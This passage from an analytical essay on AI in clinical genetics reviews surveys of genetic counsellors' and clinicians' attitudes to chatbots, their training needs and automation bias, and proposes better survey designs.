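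Daley, Griswold and colleagues (2026), again including Solomon, surveyed 217 genetic counsellors and students in the United States and Canada between October 2024 and April 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*. On AI replacing human counsellors, 22.1% had no concern, 47.2% had some, and 30.8% had moderate or great concern.

The answers show that many counsellors worry about being replaced, but not how many expect it to happen. A counsellor who thinks replacement is inevitable may be unconcerned because she retires next year, and a student who thinks it unlikely may still worry a great deal because she has just paid for her degree.

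The participants' confidence in chatbots varied by task. About 41% were confident that a chatbot could gather a family history, and 38% that it could educate patients. Only five of 199 (2.5%) were confident that it could disclose a positive result or a variant of uncertain significance. One wrote that they would not trust a chatbot as they would a colleague "unless it earns a degree, performs requisite clinical rotations, and passes a board exam". Another, whose clinic had a waiting list of more than six months, thought staff should set aside some of their fear and accept technology that could shorten the wait.

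These questions were about communication, so the answers are weak evidence about who should make the diagnosis. A counsellor could refuse to let a chatbot tell Nora's parents about her NIPBL variant but have no objection to a program classifying it.

Researchers in other fields have asked more directly about replacement. *Surveying the Digital Cytology Workflow in Italy* covers people who diagnose disease from cells, often on digital slides. Their work is similar in some ways to that of a genetics laboratory. When asked what AI would be, 80% of respondents chose a complement to human work and 10% chose a replacement for it.

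British general practitioners gave a similar answer in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*. Of the 1,004 respondents, 46% saw generative AI as a collaborator and 10% as a potential competitor that could replace their tasks. Asked about ten years ahead, 34% expected AI to change which skills mattered most, and 16% expected it to replace some core skills. The two questions measure different things, because a doctor can see AI as a collaborator today and still expect it to take over part of her job.

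*Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care* surveyed 100 psychiatrists and family doctors in Saudi Arabia about whether AI would replace clinicians in specific tasks. For writing clinical notes, 79% thought this likely, compared with between 40% and 58% for most diagnostic and assessment tasks, and between 8% and 30% for high-risk tasks such as detecting suicidal thoughts. Geneticists might similarly distinguish between suggesting a syndrome and giving a result that could lead parents to end a pregnancy, but a survey that asks only about "AI in genetics" would not show this.

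### Would more training make them better reviewers?

Nearly all participants in the Berkstresser survey (97.6%) wanted more teaching on AI in clinical care, and 89.3% said they would take a class. Only about a third had received any training, mostly at a conference or workshop. Among those with training, 69.3% rated their knowledge of AI in clinical genetics as intermediate or extensive, compared with 37.5% of those without. People who already know more may be more likely to attend a workshop, so the training may account for only part of the difference.

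Clinicians who feel knowledgeable about AI can still miss its errors. In a newsletter on AI, NSGC summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which every physician had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each physician worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. One group received only correct suggestions, while the other received deliberate errors in half the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

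The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not eliminate the physicians' automation bias. Courses for geneticists should therefore include cases in which the tool is wrong, and test whether participants notice. A lecture on how neural networks work would meet the demand for education but would not show whether participants could catch an error like the one in Ida's case.

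Training also has to produce clinicians who can review the AI's work. The newsletter distinguishes clinicians who lose skills from trainees who never develop them, a problem some educators call "never-skilling". A young geneticist who has always seen the program's list first may never learn to form her own. One proposed remedy is to have trainees commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. This should help them learn, but it may not improve the final decision, since Chanda's physicians also answered first and still made CORA's results worse.

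AI could also help with this problem. In *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence*, Rebekah Waikel, who co-wrote both American surveys, suggests using it to teach clinicians to recognise genetic conditions. One study has used artificial images of two conditions to train paediatric residents. Many rare diseases have few published photographs, so realistic images could give trainees practice they will not get in their own clinics, provided experts check that the faces are accurate.

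### Why attitudes are a poor forecast

Self-selection affects all of these results. Berkstresser and colleagues can't give a response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the flyer. Daley and colleagues emailed 1,065 counsellors, and 160 took part, of whom 51 (31.9%) used general chatbots in their clinical work. If none of the non-respondents did, the true share would be about 5%, though it is probably much higher.

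The answers are also old compared with the tools. The American and German studies finished collecting data before DeepRare's results or the Boston reanalysis appeared. Use seems to have changed quickly even between surveys. In Berkstresser's survey, no more than about one clinician in eight had used general chatbots, compared with almost a third of the counsellors in Daley's survey about a year later. The samples and questions differ, so this is only a rough sign of growth. Trust may not have grown with use, because people who use a tool more see more of its mistakes.

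Professional self-interest is harder to assess. Geneticists and counsellors have a reason to hand over repetitive work and keep the work that requires their qualifications, and their answers fit that pattern. NSGC likewise considers it essential that genetic counsellors guide how AI enters genomic medicine. But a conscientious specialist who knew where the tools fail might give the same answers. Self-interest can also favour less review, since someone with 40 reports to sign would benefit from trusting the program. These surveys don't show which motive explains the answers, so evidence of reviewers' performance should count for more than their desire to keep the role.

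Resistance may not disappear as older doctors retire. In *Privacy, bias and the clinical use of facial recognition technology*, 80% of the genetics professionals who responded supported using facial recognition in genetics, but only 28% of younger geneticists supported it strongly, compared with 56% of older ones. The counselling students in Berkstresser's survey were more willing than practising clinicians to delegate work to AI (92.7% against 76%), but also more likely to want further regulation.

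Employers may influence whether clinicians use AI more than clinicians' own attitudes do. In Daley's survey, the most common reasons for not using a genetics chatbot were that it was unavailable and that it did not fit the clinic's workflow. A third of the non-users said that their institution limited outside technology. In a 2024 survey of 1,049 physicians in 50 countries and territories, which NSGC also summarises, four in five thought that AI would improve clinical practice, but only 27.8% had used it there. Those whose institutions had AI were more than eight times as likely to have used it. A hospital that can keep AI from doctors who want it can probably also introduce AI against their wishes.

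Genomic sequencing has already changed work in genetics. Freiman, Rekab and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the evolving roles of clinical geneticists and genetic counselors*, surveyed 80 geneticists and 127 counsellors about how it had changed their responsibilities. Repeating that kind of survey as AI spreads would show which tasks people had actually stopped doing, regardless of what they had hoped or feared.

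A better survey of attitudes would describe a particular tool and patient. Researchers could tell geneticists that 99% of the diagnoses a program issued in a prospective trial were correct, then ask whether they would let it report Nora's result with a specialist's approval, with occasional audits, or with no human review. Repeating the question with 94% instead would show how much their answers depend on the program's accuracy. Researchers could also ask which arrangement geneticists expect their hospital to be using in ten years, since many may expect one they would not choose.
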